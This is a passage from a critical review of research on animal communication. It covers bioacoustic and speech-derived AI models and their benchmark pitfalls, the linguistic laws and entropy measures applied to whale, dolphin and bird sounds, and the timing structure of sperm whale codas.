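*NatureLM-audio* (Robinson, Miron and colleagues, 2025) connects a general sound encoder called BEATs to the language model Llama 3.1. The combined model is trained on recordings paired with text, including species names, captions and recordists' field notes, as well as on human speech and music. Given a recording and a question, it learns to predict the words of the answer. A user can then ask which species is calling, or whether a bird is a chick or an adult, without training a new classifier.

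Robinson and colleagues tested the model on BEANS-Zero, which extends BEANS and allows no further training for individual tasks. One test used 200 species left out of the training data. The model named the right species for 34.3% of the recordings, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

The model was trained on no recordings of the tested species, but the language model could have learned their names from text, and the test included only species whose genus had at least 150 examples in the training data. The scoring may have helped too. The 34.3% comes from the version in which the model wrote out the full classification, from phylum down to species, and the researchers matched each answer to the candidate name with the closest spelling. If a recording of an excluded sparrow led the model to write the classification of a related sparrow from its training, the two classifications would differ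 only in the last word, so the matching could turn a wrong answer into the right one. When the model gave common names instead, it scored 18.1%. The test is good evidence that related species sound alike in ways the model can use, which would help someone surveying a forest, but weaker evidence that the model can identify an unfamiliar species.

### Which training choices matter

Developers have trained these models on different data and tested them in different ways, so their published scores are hard to compare. Miron and colleagues evaluated 19 models on 26 datasets. They froze each model and, for most tasks, trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings, a method called linear probing. They also trained new models on animal recordings, general audio from AudioSet, or both. AudioSet is a large collection that includes some animal sounds. The table gives the average accuracy on the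 BEANS classification tasks.

| Training sound | EfficientNet, trained with labels | EAT, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| General audio | 0.651 | 0.704 |
| Animal recordings | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.800 | 0.709 |

EfficientNet and EAT are different kinds of network, so results are best compared within each column. Animal recordings help a great deal when a network trains with labels, but when it trains without them, it hardly matters whether the sound comes from animals, which agrees with Hagiwara's control. A plausible reason is that a network needs species labels to learn which small differences separate one bird species from another, while filling in gaps in recordings teaches it about sound in general.

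Combining the two methods gave the best overall results. BEATs, which had learned from general audio without labels, scored 0.774 on BEANS classification, and 0.832 after further training on labelled animal recordings and general audio. On BirdSet, a benchmark of natural soundscapes with many birds, its score rose from 0.129 to 0.294, compared with 0.233 for Perch. Miron and colleagues recommend a mixture of animal and general sound in both stages of training, but their best overall model used it only in the second. They couldn't repeat the first stage of BEATs because its training code isn't public.

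Models trained without labels had one clear advantage, a smaller drop in performance on recordings with more background noise. Many archive recordings come from a microphone pointed at one animal, while a recorder left in a forest picks up all the sounds around it. On a retrieval measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models trained with labels scored 0.09 lower on the second kind of recording than on the first, while models trained without labels scored only 0.01 lower. The two kinds of recording also covered different species and tasks, so background noise may not explain the whole difference.

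### A model for five dolphins

A model that covers thousands of species may miss small differences within one of them. Semenzin, Mustun and colleagues (2026), in *Dolph2Vec*, trained a version of wav2vec 2.0 only on bottlenose dolphins. They used 100 hours of recordings, which they estimate contain 180,000 whistles, from five known dolphins in a Red Sea enclosure that the animals could leave.

Researchers tested Dolph2Vec on six types of dolphin whistle, including signature whistles, which are distinctive to one dolphin and work rather like names. A simple classifier identified the type correctly 82.0% of the time from Dolph2Vec's embeddings, 76.3% from AVES-bio's and 61.6% from an averaged spectrogram. The second task was detecting whistles in half-second segments and classifying them by type. Dolph2Vec scored 67.8 out of 100, BioLingual, a general model trained on captioned animal sounds,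 scored 67.6, and the averaged spectrogram scored 65.5. The differences between these three scores are smaller than the variation between test runs.

It isn't clear how much of the lead in classification comes from what the model learned about dolphins. The training audio came from the same animals and the same enclosure as most of the test whistles, so the model may also have learned about the site. Semenzin and colleagues balanced the whistle types across their test sets but don't report separating them by recording day. They suggest that the best results may come from fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of recordings from one species. This would also make the comparison fairer, because both models would have learned from the same dolphins.

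### Speech models applied to animal calls

In *Can Self-Supervised Neural Representations Pre-Trained on Human Speech distinguish Animal Callers?*, Sarkar and Magimai-Doss (2023) tested speech models on the calls of ten infant marmosets and found that the models' embeddings carried information about the caller. Two later studies cover more species.

In *Crossing the Species Divide*, Cauzinille, Miron and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers for the BEANS tasks on embeddings from three frozen speech models, HuBERT, WavLM and XEUS. The best speech model was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten dogs was barking, the same as the fine-tuned AVES-bio. For ten Egyptian fruit bats, the best speech model scored 77% and AVES-bio 75%. For 264 bird species, AVES-bio scored 60% and the best speech model 38%. Cauzinille and colleagues ran each training only once, so the two-point gap for bats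 may be luck.

*Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (Arias-Vergara, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frozen models on rock hyraxes, zebra finches, little owls and infant marmosets. It tested whether a classifier could identify the caller in all four species and the call type in three. The best speech model was significantly better than the best animal-trained model in three of these seven tests, and the other four showed no significant difference. The largest gap was in identifying individual finches, where Whisper, a model trained to transcribe speech, scored 0.581 and the best animal-trained model scored 0.485. These scores are the proportion of correct answers for each bird, averaged so that every bird counts equally.

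Each layer of a network represents a sound differently, and both studies also found that the choice of layer matters. For animal sounds, early or middle layers worked best in HuBERT and similar models, which take in the raw sound wave. Deeper layers worked best in models such as BEATs, which take in a spectrogram. Miron and colleagues used only the final layer, which may have put some models at a disadvantage, including BirdAVES, a version of AVES trained on more bird sound. BirdAVES scored 0.705 on BEANS classification, against 0.796 for BirdNET. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (2026) raises the related concern that a simple classifier can miss information spread across several layers or over time.

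### Why transfer works

People and most of the animals in these tests make sounds with pitches, overtones, sudden onsets and rising or falling contours. A network that has learned to represent these features in speech can also represent them in a bark. This explanation relies on shared acoustics, so it doesn't require the sounds to serve similar purposes.

In an essay on what it calls Animal Language Processing, the Earth Species Project raises the open question of whether models trained on birds, bats and marine mammals might reveal structural "axes" of communication shared across species. If such axes exist, a model might transfer well between species because they organise their signals in similar ways.

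Several results favour shared acoustics. Speech models can identify sounds that have nothing to do with conversation. In tests by Cauzinille and colleagues, the best model recognised mosquito species from their wingbeats 79% of the time, against 35% for chance. Speech models also classified 50 kinds of everyday sound, such as rain and chainsaws, with up to 81% accuracy. The researchers found no sign that transfer works better for species more closely related to humans, though the datasets differed too much for a strict comparison.

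The results by layer support the same conclusion. Early layers of speech models mostly represent acoustic detail, and scores on animal tasks fell in the deeper layers. Arias-Vergara and colleagues compared models with the same design and found that training on more languages had at most a small and inconsistent benefit, although it might have made a model less tied to the sounds of English. Cauzinille and colleagues had suggested that many languages might help, partly because XEUS, which was trained on more than 4,000, did well on some tasks. In the later study, XEUS was the weakest model on both kinds of task.

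Even an untrained network captures some of the information needed to classify animal sounds. With random weights, HuBERT scored about ten percentage points above chance on animal tasks. In Dolph2Vec, knowing which codebook entry matched a slice of sound removed 28% of the uncertainty about the type of whistle, compared with 17% in an untrained copy of the network. When Semenzin and colleagues shuffled the order of the slices within whistles, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 75.1%. Most of what the classifier needed was therefore in the short slices, though dolphins may listen for something else.

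One result may show transfer of something more abstract. Robinson and colleagues trained NatureLM-audio with and without speech and music, then tested whether it could tell one zebra finch from several. The version trained with speech and music was right 67.7% of the time, while the other answered "more than one" every time and scored exactly 50%. But the speech training included counting speakers, and the music training included counting instruments. The model may have learned to separate overlapping voices, or it may only have learned how to respond to a question about number.

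These results don't rule out shared communicative structure, because a test that networks can pass using acoustics alone doesn't show whether such structure is also present. To separate the explanations, researchers could train three copies of a network: one on normal speech, one on speech cut into short pieces and shuffled, and one on non-communicative sounds with similar pitches and rhythms. If all three transferred equally well to animal sounds, the structure of speech would not explain the benefit. Hagiwara's control doesn't settle this, because his random clips came from collections that include speech and animal sounds.

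The test task would also have to depend on communication. Researchers could look for pairs of calls that sound alike but get different responses from animals, and pairs that sound different but get the same response. A network that had learned something about communication from other species should sort these pairs better than one trained on matched noise. Finding that many species' alarm calls lie in the same region of an embedding would not be enough, because frightened animals may produce harsh sounds for physical reasons, and a network could group the calls by harshness.

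*Structure Across Voices* (2026) is suitably cautious about such comparisons. It uses frozen encoders to measure whale codas, human speech sounds, finch syllables and marmoset calls in a common way, and treats the resulting groups only as a step in the measurement.

### When a good score misleads

A digital recording captures frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Most speech models take 16,000 samples a second, so they lose everything above 8 kHz, where many bats and dolphins produce much of their sound. Miron and colleagues used this rate for all the models they trained and acknowledge that it leaves out important sound for some species.

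Losing the higher frequencies doesn't always lower the score. Cauzinille and colleagues found that restoring them in fruit bat calls did not improve results, and that lowering the calls towards the pitch of speech made results worse. Semenzin and colleagues found the opposite with dolphins. They gave AVES recordings with 44,100 samples a second, although it had been trained at 16,000. Each whistle would therefore reach the network almost three times as long and correspondingly lower in pitch, but the results improved, perhaps because the high frequencies were still there. The bat result shows only that a program can tell ten bats apart by the part of their calls below 8 kHz. The bats themselves may rely on the rest.

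Background sound is a harder problem because it can raise the score. Arias-Vergara and colleagues tried to keep each recording session entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data when identifying callers. Thirteen of their 33 zebra finches had too few sessions for this, so calls from the same session appeared in both. Whisper scored 0.81 on those 13 birds and 0.44 on the other 20. The gap may not be due entirely to the sessions, since the two groups contain different birds, but every model's score on little owls also fell by between 0.19 and 0.37 when the researchers separated the recordings properly. The higher scores came partly from recognising the session rather than the bird. Removing background noise isn't a simple remedy, because the denoising program they tried seemed to remove frequencies that helped to identify the animals.

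Test recordings may also overlap with a model's training data. Robinson and colleagues found that NatureLM-audio named the right species for 77.8% of recordings in a set of 264 birds, compared with 74.4% for Perch and 60.9% for BirdNET. They had excluded that set from NatureLM-audio's training data, but they note that BirdNET and Perch had trained on data that overlapped substantially with the bird tests. Miron and colleagues leave out BirdNET's results on BirdSet for the same reason. A biologist can't infer from a high score on species in the training data how well the model will do on a species that nobody has labelled.

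### What the benchmarks measure

Even a fair score on these benchmarks usually shows only that a model can detect or identify animals. Seven of the ten BEANS tasks involve detecting or identifying species, and two involve identifying individual bats or dogs. Only the gibbon task involves call types. The dog task is to identify which dog barked, although the recordings come from three situations (disturbance, isolation and play) and decoding needs that kind of context.

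Newer tests include distinguishing types of call. One BEANS-Zero task is to tell a bird's song from its other calls, which NatureLM-audio did with 87.1% accuracy. On the three gibbon call types, it scored 0.005 out of 1, below the 0.013 that the language model scored without any sound. Miron and colleagues added four datasets of call types, including ones from giant otters and killer whales, and tested whether k-means could recover the types from the embeddings. Even when they gave it the number of types, the best average agreement between the clusters and the types was 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1.

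Models that score well on identification are useful for conservation and can save biologists months of labelling, but their scores are little evidence that they capture meaning. Most people can recognise a friend's voice through a wall without making out a word. The call-type tasks come closer to testing communication, but they are scored against categories that biologists chose and the animals may not share.

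## Zipf's law, entropy and other sequence statistics

Once biologists have a set of units, they can count how often each one occurs and record the order they come in, without knowing what the units mean. Most of the statistics they use come from research on human language, so when an animal's sounds match the pattern of English words, researchers often describe them as "language-like". But very simple processes can produce some of the same patterns.

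### Three laws from linguistics

The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf ranked the words in long texts from most to least common. The second word on such a list occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In general, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is

$$f(r)=\frac{C}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where *C* depends on the length of the text and *α* is close to 1. This is Zipf's rank-frequency law, usually just called Zipf's law. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes it gives a straight line with a slope of −*α*, so a slope of −1 falls at 45 degrees. Animal data often bend at the top, where the most common units occur less often than the line predicts. The Zipf-Mandelbrot formula, *C*/(*r* + *b*)<sup>*α*</sup>, allows for this bend. Its extra parameter lets it fit more kinds of data, so a good fit tells us less.

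Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency of common units to be short. Analysts test for it by looking for a negative correlation between how often a unit occurs and how long it lasts.

Menzerath's law is that longer sequences have shorter parts. Long words tend to have shorter syllables, for example. A common test fits the line

$$\ln d = a + b\,\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of parts in a sequence and *d* is how long each part lasts. The law holds if *b* is negative.

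Many researchers see all three laws as signs of compression, meaning that the sender conveys the same message with less effort. Menzerath's law can also be explained more simply by the size of an animal's lungs. If an animal always sings until it runs out of breath after *T* seconds, each note in a song of *n* notes lasts about *T*/*n* seconds, so its songs follow the law with *b* equal to −1.

### What a monkey at a typewriter would produce

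Zipf's law has an even simpler explanation, in which a monkey hits keys at random on a typewriter with *M* letters and a space bar. It hits each key with probability 1/(*M* + 1), and a "word" is any string of letters between two spaces.

To type a particular word of *L* letters, the monkey must hit the right letter *L* times and then the space bar. The probability is

$$p=\left(\frac{1}{M+1}\right)^{L+1}$$

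Short words are therefore more common than long ones and come higher in the ranking. There are *M* possible words of one letter, *M*² of two letters and *M<sup>L</sup>* of *L* letters, so the rank of a word with *L* letters is roughly proportional to *M<sup>L</sup>*. Turning this around, *L* is roughly ln *r* / ln *M*, plus a constant. Substituting this into the probability gives

$$p\;\propto\;(M+1)^{-\ln r/\ln M}=r^{-\ln(M+1)/\ln M}$$

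This is Zipf's law with *α* = ln(*M* + 1)/ln *M*. With two letters *α* is about 1.58, and with 26 it is about 1.01, so the monkey's slope is almost exactly the one that Zipf's law predicts for English. Berman (2025), in *Zipf Distributions from Two-Stage Symbolic Processes*, gives a more general formula for a space bar that the monkey hits with probability *q*:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln M}$$

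If the monkey hits the space bar one time in five on a 26-letter keyboard, *α* is still only 1.07.

The monkey's typing also follows the law of abbreviation, because every two-letter word is more likely than every three-letter word. Its graph is only roughly a straight line. Words of the same length are equally likely, so they form steps, which blur if some letters are more likely than others. According to *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (2025), random typing belongs to the same mathematical class of coding systems as human languages, but a system can obey Zipf's law without coding optimally.

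Berman's derivation shows that Zipf's law can appear in symbol sequences without meaning. It doesn't establish Berman's broader conclusion that the law results from the geometry of those sequences, not from meaning or efficiency. English speakers choose words from a vocabulary instead of hitting letters at random, so their curve may have another cause. Still, a Zipf curve in animal sounds isn't enough to show that they carry meaning, because a meaningless process can produce the same curve. Semple (2023) and two co-authors reviewed evidence of linguistic laws throughout biology, including in genomes and proteins, which have no speakers.

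### The dispute over dolphin whistles

In 1999 Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle applied Zipf's law to the whistles of bottlenose dolphins. They used cluster analysis to sort the whistles into types, then counted each type. Alternator's *Are Dolphins' Clicks Used for Communication?* reports that the counts fell along a line similar to the one for human texts. Doyle told The World (2019) that two calves born at Marine World, a park in California, had a flatter line until they were 20 months old, and he compared this to the babbling of human babies. A flatter line means that a calf uses its whistle types more evenly than adults do.

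Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005), in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, objected that a process as simple as rolling dice can produce the same line, so the line doesn't show that whistles carry information. McCowan, Doyle and colleagues (2005), in *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies*, defended using the slope to compare ages and species, which doesn't require it to prove that dolphins have language.

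Both sides had a point, because they were defending different claims. The slope is poor evidence of meaning, as the typing monkey illustrates. But if it changes with age, something about the calves' whistling has changed, even if random processes can produce either slope. The evidence for the developmental claim is weak because it comes from only two calves, the slope depends on how the program divides whistles into types, and estimates from small samples are biased.

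Dice are also a limited model of dolphin whistling. In random typing, words obey Zipf's law because they consist of smaller pieces, whereas McCowan and her colleagues counted whole whistles. Some dolphin whistle types are also significantly associated with particular behavioural contexts, which dice rolls lack. These associations are better evidence of communication than any Zipf curve. Common whistle types are associated with more contexts than rare ones, much as common English words tend to have more meanings, but this comparison is less convincing because analysts have more examples of common whistles and can detect more of their associations.

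The evidence for the curve itself is also unsettled. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* describes the evidence as mixed for dolphins and heterogeneous for humpback whales.

### Cutting up whale song as a baby cuts up speech

Only male humpback whales sing, and their songs are among the longest and most elaborate of any animal. A song consists of individual sounds arranged into phrases, which the whale repeats to make themes. At any one time, most males in a population sing the same version, which they learn from each other and which changes over the years. In *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure* (2025), Arnon, Kirby and colleagues asked whether a system passed on in this way would develop some of the statistics of human language.

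They first needed units to count. Previous researchers had counted individual sounds and found the bent Zipf-Mandelbrot curve. Arnon and colleagues instead borrowed a method from research on how babies find words in continuous speech. In "pretty baby", the syllable "ty" often follows "pret", but many different syllables can follow "ty", so a baby who has heard enough English could guess that a word ends there. The measure is the transitional probability, the share of occasions on which one sound follows another:

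$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

The program cut the song wherever this probability fell to less than half its previous value. A fall from 0.95 to 0.45 would produce a cut, but a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 would not. The researchers ran the program separately on each of eight years of recordings from one population, and it made an average of 1,562 cuts per year.

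Arnon and colleagues found that the resulting pieces followed Zipf's law, with an average *R*² of 0.93, where 1 means the line fits perfectly. The single sounds and the themes marked by human experts fitted less well. The result held under looser and stricter rules for cutting, and under two other methods, one that used the two preceding sounds and one that worked backwards from the following sound. Common pieces also contained fewer sounds than rare ones, as the law of abbreviation predicts (*R*² = 0.62).

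The team used two null models, each run 1,000 times. The first shuffled the sounds within each song, which kept their frequencies but destroyed their order. The second kept the order of the sounds and the lengths of the pieces but shifted all the cuts by the same random number of places, so they no longer fell at drops in probability. The real song fitted Zipf's law better than both, by 23 standard deviations compared with the shuffled songs and 14 compared with the songs with shifted cuts. These controls rule out the possibility that any skewed set of sounds would fit equally well when cut into pieces.

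They leave two other problems. The first is that *R*² is a lenient test on ranked data. Ranking guarantees that the counts fall from left to right, so many skewed distributions look fairly straight on a logarithmic graph. A harder test would compare Zipf's law with other skewed curves. The large numbers of standard deviations don't help, because they measure distance from the shuffled songs rather than closeness to Zipf's law.

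The second problem is that the moved cuts may divide a repeated phrase differently when it recurs, because each depends on sounds several places away. This would produce many rare fragments. The original rule depends on three neighbouring sounds, so it cuts a repeated phrase in the same places each time. Some of the real song's advantage could therefore come from consistent cutting, whether or not the drops in probability are natural boundaries. Researchers could check this with a control that cuts just as consistently, but at arbitrarily chosen combinations of three sounds.

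Even if both problems turn out to be minor, the result is not evidence of what the songs mean. Arnon and colleagues do not claim that whale song has meaning, and they point out that music also follows Zipf's law. Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* includes the comment that whale song may be closer to music than to language. It is also unknown whether whales notice the pieces.

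### Structure that comes from learning

Experiments with people show how this structure can arise without meaning. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, Arnon and Kirby used a memory game unrelated to language. People learned and reproduced meaningless sequences, and other people then learned those reproductions. The sequences developed recognisable parts whose frequencies came to follow Zipf's law.

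*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* found the law of abbreviation in a similar task. It was absent from the random starting sequences, appeared in the first generation of learners and grew no stronger afterwards. The average correlation between length and frequency was −0.31, close to the roughly −0.3 typical of natural languages. Participants were not communicating with anyone, so the effort of producing the sequences may have been enough to cause the pattern.

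Arnon and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened to whale song, with each generation passing on the parts that were easiest to learn. They predicted that other learned songs would show the same pattern. According to Scientific American, Arnon, Kirby and the biopsychologist Kazuo Okanoya later cut up a few hundred samples of birdsong in the same way and again found a close match to Zipf's law. *Zebra finches transform manipulated songs with shuffled syllables to exhibit linguistic laws* (Youngblood, 2026) also supports a role for learning, since the birds heard songs with the syllables in random order and changed them as they learned.

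The evidence so far supports the prediction, but it comes from birdsong and whale song, which are both learned. To show that learning is responsible, researchers would also need to apply the method to call sequences that are not learned. If those fitted equally well, cultural transmission would not be the explanation.

### Efficiency across whale species

Youngblood (2024), in *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, addressed the choice of units by sorting syllables into types at three levels of detail. He found strong evidence for all three linguistic laws. In 2025 he extended the work on abbreviation and Menzerath's law to whales and dolphins, combining 24 earlier studies of 16 species. The combined data contained 65,511 sequences and 610,219 measurements of either a sound's length or the time from the start of one sound to the start of the next. He compared these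 with recordings of 51 human languages.

Eleven of the 16 species followed Menzerath's law, including six of the seven baleen whales, such as humpbacks and blue whales, but only five of the nine toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins. The effect in these 11 species was at least about as strong as in human languages, and it was much stronger in humpbacks.

The null hypothesis here was a slope of zero, which is easier to reject than a null model of an animal with limited breath. A physical cause is plausible because African penguins, which don't learn their calls, and canaries deafened before they could learn a song also follow Menzerath's law. If humpbacks follow the law more strongly than people do, its strength can't measure how close a system is to language.

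Menzerath's law predicts that longer songs have shorter sounds. In North Pacific right whales, longer songs had longer sounds, but mostly because the data pooled four types of song that differ in both the number and the length of their sounds. When Youngblood analysed the types separately, the slopes were −0.11, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, compared with a strong positive slope in the pooled data. In killer whales, longer series of calls had slightly shorter calls, but calls with more elements did not have shorter elements.

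Testing the law of abbreviation requires distinct types of sound, and only five species had suitable data. Two of them, humpbacks and blue whales, followed the law. The blue whale result is weak evidence for the law because the whales in this population used only two types of call in their sequences, so the more common call had an even chance of being the shorter one by luck.

Evidence from primates is also mixed. *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)* reports that most of the evidence from three species that sing duets goes against Menzerath's law, and *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication* finds that support for abbreviation in small apes depends on which unit researchers analyse. These exceptions make it hard to call compression a universal rule of animal communication. They also suggest that researchers who report a positive result at one level of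 analysis should report results at the other levels too.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

A Zipf curve ignores order. If someone shuffled every word in a novel, the curve would stay the same. To measure order, researchers use entropy, which comes from Shannon's theory of information. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which unit will occur:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose an animal has four calls with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The logarithms give 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and weighting each by its probability gives

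$$H=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(2)+\tfrac18(3)+\tfrac18(3)=1.75\text{ bits}$$

If all four calls were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits. The animal in the example is slightly more predictable because it uses one call more often than the others.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the previous unit, *Y*:

$$H(X\mid Y)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2 p(x\mid y)$$

If one bird strictly alternates between two notes and another picks each note by tossing a coin, both use the notes equally often, so each song has an entropy of 1 bit per note. The conditional entropy of a note given the previous one is zero for the first bird and 1 bit for the second. The difference between entropy and conditional entropy is the mutual information between one note and the next.

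Entropy sets an upper limit on how much a sequence could convey, but high entropy isn't a sign of a rich message. Rolls of a fair die have an entropy of about 2.6 bits each and carry no message. In *Information entropy of humpback whale songs*, Suzuki, Buck and Tyack estimated that the order of sounds in a humpback's song could carry less than one bit per second. Whales might convey more through details that the analysis left out, such as small variations in pitch, but the song is so predictable that the choice of the next sound can convey little.

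### Too many histories and too little data

Researchers often want to know whether an animal's next call depends on more than the one before it. They can calculate conditional entropy with one previous call, then two, then three, but a continuing fall is not enough to show longer dependence, because the calculated value nearly always falls, even for random sequences.

The 32 coda forms that Sinha and Chavan found in sperm whale recordings illustrate why. They allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible histories of two units, but the larger version of the collection had only 1,952 codas, an average of fewer than two per history. If a history occurs only once in the data, only one unit has followed it, and the formula gives that unit a 100% chance of following it again.

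The error can be large. Suppose a machine produced 1,952 codas by picking uniformly at random among the 32 forms. Knowing the last two codas would not help predict the next one, so the true conditional entropy would be 5 bits. But counting what followed each two-coda history and putting the proportions into the formula would give about 1.3 bits, as if the context had removed nearly three quarters of the uncertainty. The problem is far worse for three-coda histories, because there are 32,768 of them.

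One remedy is to run the same calculation on shuffled data and see how much of the apparent structure remains. Another is to test models on held-out data, where a model that has memorised rare histories will do worse than one with a shorter memory. Neither remedy can supply information missing from the data, so a small collection may not be enough to show how far back the animal's memory goes.

### How far back the order goes

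The usual starting point is a first-order Markov model, in which the next unit depends only on the current one. For 32 units, this model has 992 probabilities to estimate, while a second-order model, which uses the last two units, has 31,744. There is therefore often only enough data to estimate the first-order model, even though the next unit may also depend on earlier ones.

It fails on some quite ordinary songs. Suppose a bird usually repeats a syllable five times before moving on. A first-order model gives the syllable the same chance of repeating each time, because the model doesn't know how many repeats have already happened. If that chance is *p*, a run of exactly *k* syllables has a probability of

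$$(1-p)\,p^{k-1}$$

which is always highest at *k* = 1. The model would predict that single syllables are the most common, whatever the value of *p*.

A hidden Markov model can solve this by adding states that the listener doesn't observe directly. It might have five states that all produce the same syllable, so that moving through them amounts to counting. It needs far fewer probabilities than a model that stores them for every possible history of five units. The states are a convenience for the analyst and need not correspond to anything in the bird's brain.

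Another approach measures the mutual information between units *d* places apart. In a Markov model with a short memory, mutual information falls exponentially as *d* grows. If a song has phrases within larger phrases, distant units can remain related, and mutual information falls more slowly, roughly as a power of *d*. Youngblood found that the decline in house finch song was consistent with this kind of nested structure. Pooling recordings from birds or days with different repertoires can also produce a slow decline, and the same problem may have produced Sinha and Chavan's apparent rule spanning three codas.

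The evidence for long-range order is stronger in humpbacks. Suzuki and his colleagues found patterns that repeated every 6 to 8 sounds and others that repeated every 180 to 400. They argued that no Markov model estimated from the recordings could represent both. In *Information theory analysis of Australian humpback whale song*, Miksis-Olds, Buck and colleagues found similar nested structure in a different population and estimated that the order of sounds carries about 35 bits of information in an average song.

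A whale has to remember its place in a song to repeat short patterns within a long one. This long-range order is evidence about how the whale produces the song, but it doesn't require the song to refer to anything. A music box also repeats short patterns within a long one.

### Lining up dolphin recordings

All these methods need someone to divide the sounds into types first. Kohlsdorf, Herzing and Starner (2026), in *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment*, tried to find shared patterns without that step, by adapting a program that biologists use to compare DNA.

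Sequence alignment inserts gaps so that matching parts line up. To compare ABCD with ACD, for example, a program writes the second as A_CD. It gives points for matches, subtracts points for gaps and mismatches, and finds the arrangement with the highest total. To compare many sequences, it aligns the most similar ones first and then combines the groups.

Two sounds are never exactly identical in the way that two letters can be. The researchers therefore divided each recording into overlapping windows of about a third of a second and used a version of Whisper, the speech model, that they had trained further on dolphin sounds to turn each window into 128 numbers. They scored the similarity of two windows, *u* and *v*, as

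$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical windows and approaches 0 as they become more different. The setting *σ* controls how quickly it falls.

The team applied the method to Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas, using 58 recordings of adults in aggressive encounters and 96 of juveniles in play fights. The alignments made some shared patterns easier to see, including the bursts of clicks that aggressive dolphins synchronise. The method seems useful for helping biologists look through recordings.

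The comparison of ages is less convincing. Kohlsdorf and colleagues conclude that adult calls are more stereotyped, partly because gaps in the juvenile alignments were more fragmented. But their other results suggest the opposite. The juvenile alignments had fewer gaps (41% against 56%), included a larger share of the recordings (80% against 69%) and had more consistent sound groups within each column. Most of the adult recordings also came from two sessions in 2021, while the juvenile ones came from six sessions over several years. Adults might sound more alike because the team recorded them on fewer occasions.

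The quality measures also need careful interpretation, because the program that grouped the sounds was rewarded for putting sounds from the same column together, which partly builds in agreement within columns. A poor alignment can even get a perfect score. When the researchers replaced their model with standard acoustic measurements, the program spread the recordings over 6,327 columns, 97% of them gaps. The published figures work out at about one recording per column, so every column was perfectly consistent because there was nothing in it to compare.

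The researchers acknowledge that a good alignment doesn't show that the matching sounds serve the same function for dolphins. Playback could test this, but they rule out broadcasting aggressive sounds because it might start fights or disrupt the group. They could still check whether the patterns reappear in recordings of other dolphins on other days, and whether the patterns distinguish fights from other noisy encounters.

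## Sperm whale codas: the corpus findings and the dispute over "vowels"

Some of the boldest claims about structure inside an animal's calls concern sperm whales, and they rest largely on one collection of recordings from the Caribbean island of Dominica. Researchers have used it to study the timing of the clicks in a coda and, more recently, how the clicks sound. The work on timing is fairly secure as a description, but the work on sound has led to a public argument about whether whales have anything like vowels.

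### The Dominica recordings

*Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Dominica Sperm Whale Project recorded female and young whales along the island's west coast between 2005 and 2018. At first the team used hydrophones, or underwater microphones, from a boat. From 2014 it also used a 9-metre pole to place suction-cup tags on the whales. Each tag recorded sound and the whale's depth and movements. The team tagged 25 whales, using 42 tags, from 11 social units, the family groups in which females and young live. It identified the animals from photographs of their tails.

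Sharma and colleagues used 8,719 codas from this collection, made by at least 60 whales by their conservative estimate. All the whales belonged to EC-1, a clan of about 400 animals. A clan is a large set of social units that share a dialect, or characteristic repertoire of codas. Two clans live in the waters around Dominica but keep apart socially. Biologists believe that whales learn their dialects rather than inherit them, and *WhAM* (2025) cites work by Leitao and colleagues that found signs of learning between clans as well.

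Researchers usually classify codas by click count and timing. The most common type in EC-1 is 1+1+3, which has two widely spaced clicks followed by three quick ones. Another type, 5R1, has five evenly spaced clicks, and 5R2 has the same pattern but lasts longer. Researchers have listed about 150 types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean. Differences in timing identify a whale's clan, and in some codas they also give clues to its social unit or individual identity.

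A few coda types would be enough to mark a clan, so clan identity doesn't explain why whales have so many. It also doesn't explain why codas of the same type vary in length, which earlier researchers had noticed but not explained.

### Rhythm and tempo

Sharma and colleagues began by splitting the old coda types into two properties. If the gaps between a coda's clicks are *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

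$$D=t_1+t_2+\cdots,\qquad \text{rhythm}=\left(\frac{t_1}{D},\frac{t_2}{D},\ldots\right)$$

*D* is the coda's duration, which determines its tempo. Suppose one coda has gaps of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds, and another has gaps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The codas last 1.2 and 0.9 seconds, but dividing each gap by its coda's duration gives the same rhythm for both, with each of the first two gaps taking up a third of the coda.

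The team used 18 rhythms from an earlier clustering study and found five tempos by placing a small smooth bump at every recorded duration, adding the bumps together and counting the peaks. Wider bumps merge neighbouring peaks and narrower ones can create extra peaks, so the count of five depends partly on the bump width.

Each tempo occurred with at least three rhythms, but the paper reports only that each rhythm occurred with at least one tempo. Some rhythms may therefore always have the same tempo, so the claim that whales can combine these features "freely" is too strong, though they clearly reuse some rhythms at different speeds.

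### Rubato and ornamentation

Sharma and colleagues use "rubato", the musical term for varying tempo during a performance, to describe gradual changes in duration over a series of codas with the same rhythm and tempo type. They tested for it with the 3,948 codas from tag recordings, which preserve the order of the codas and identify which whale made each one.

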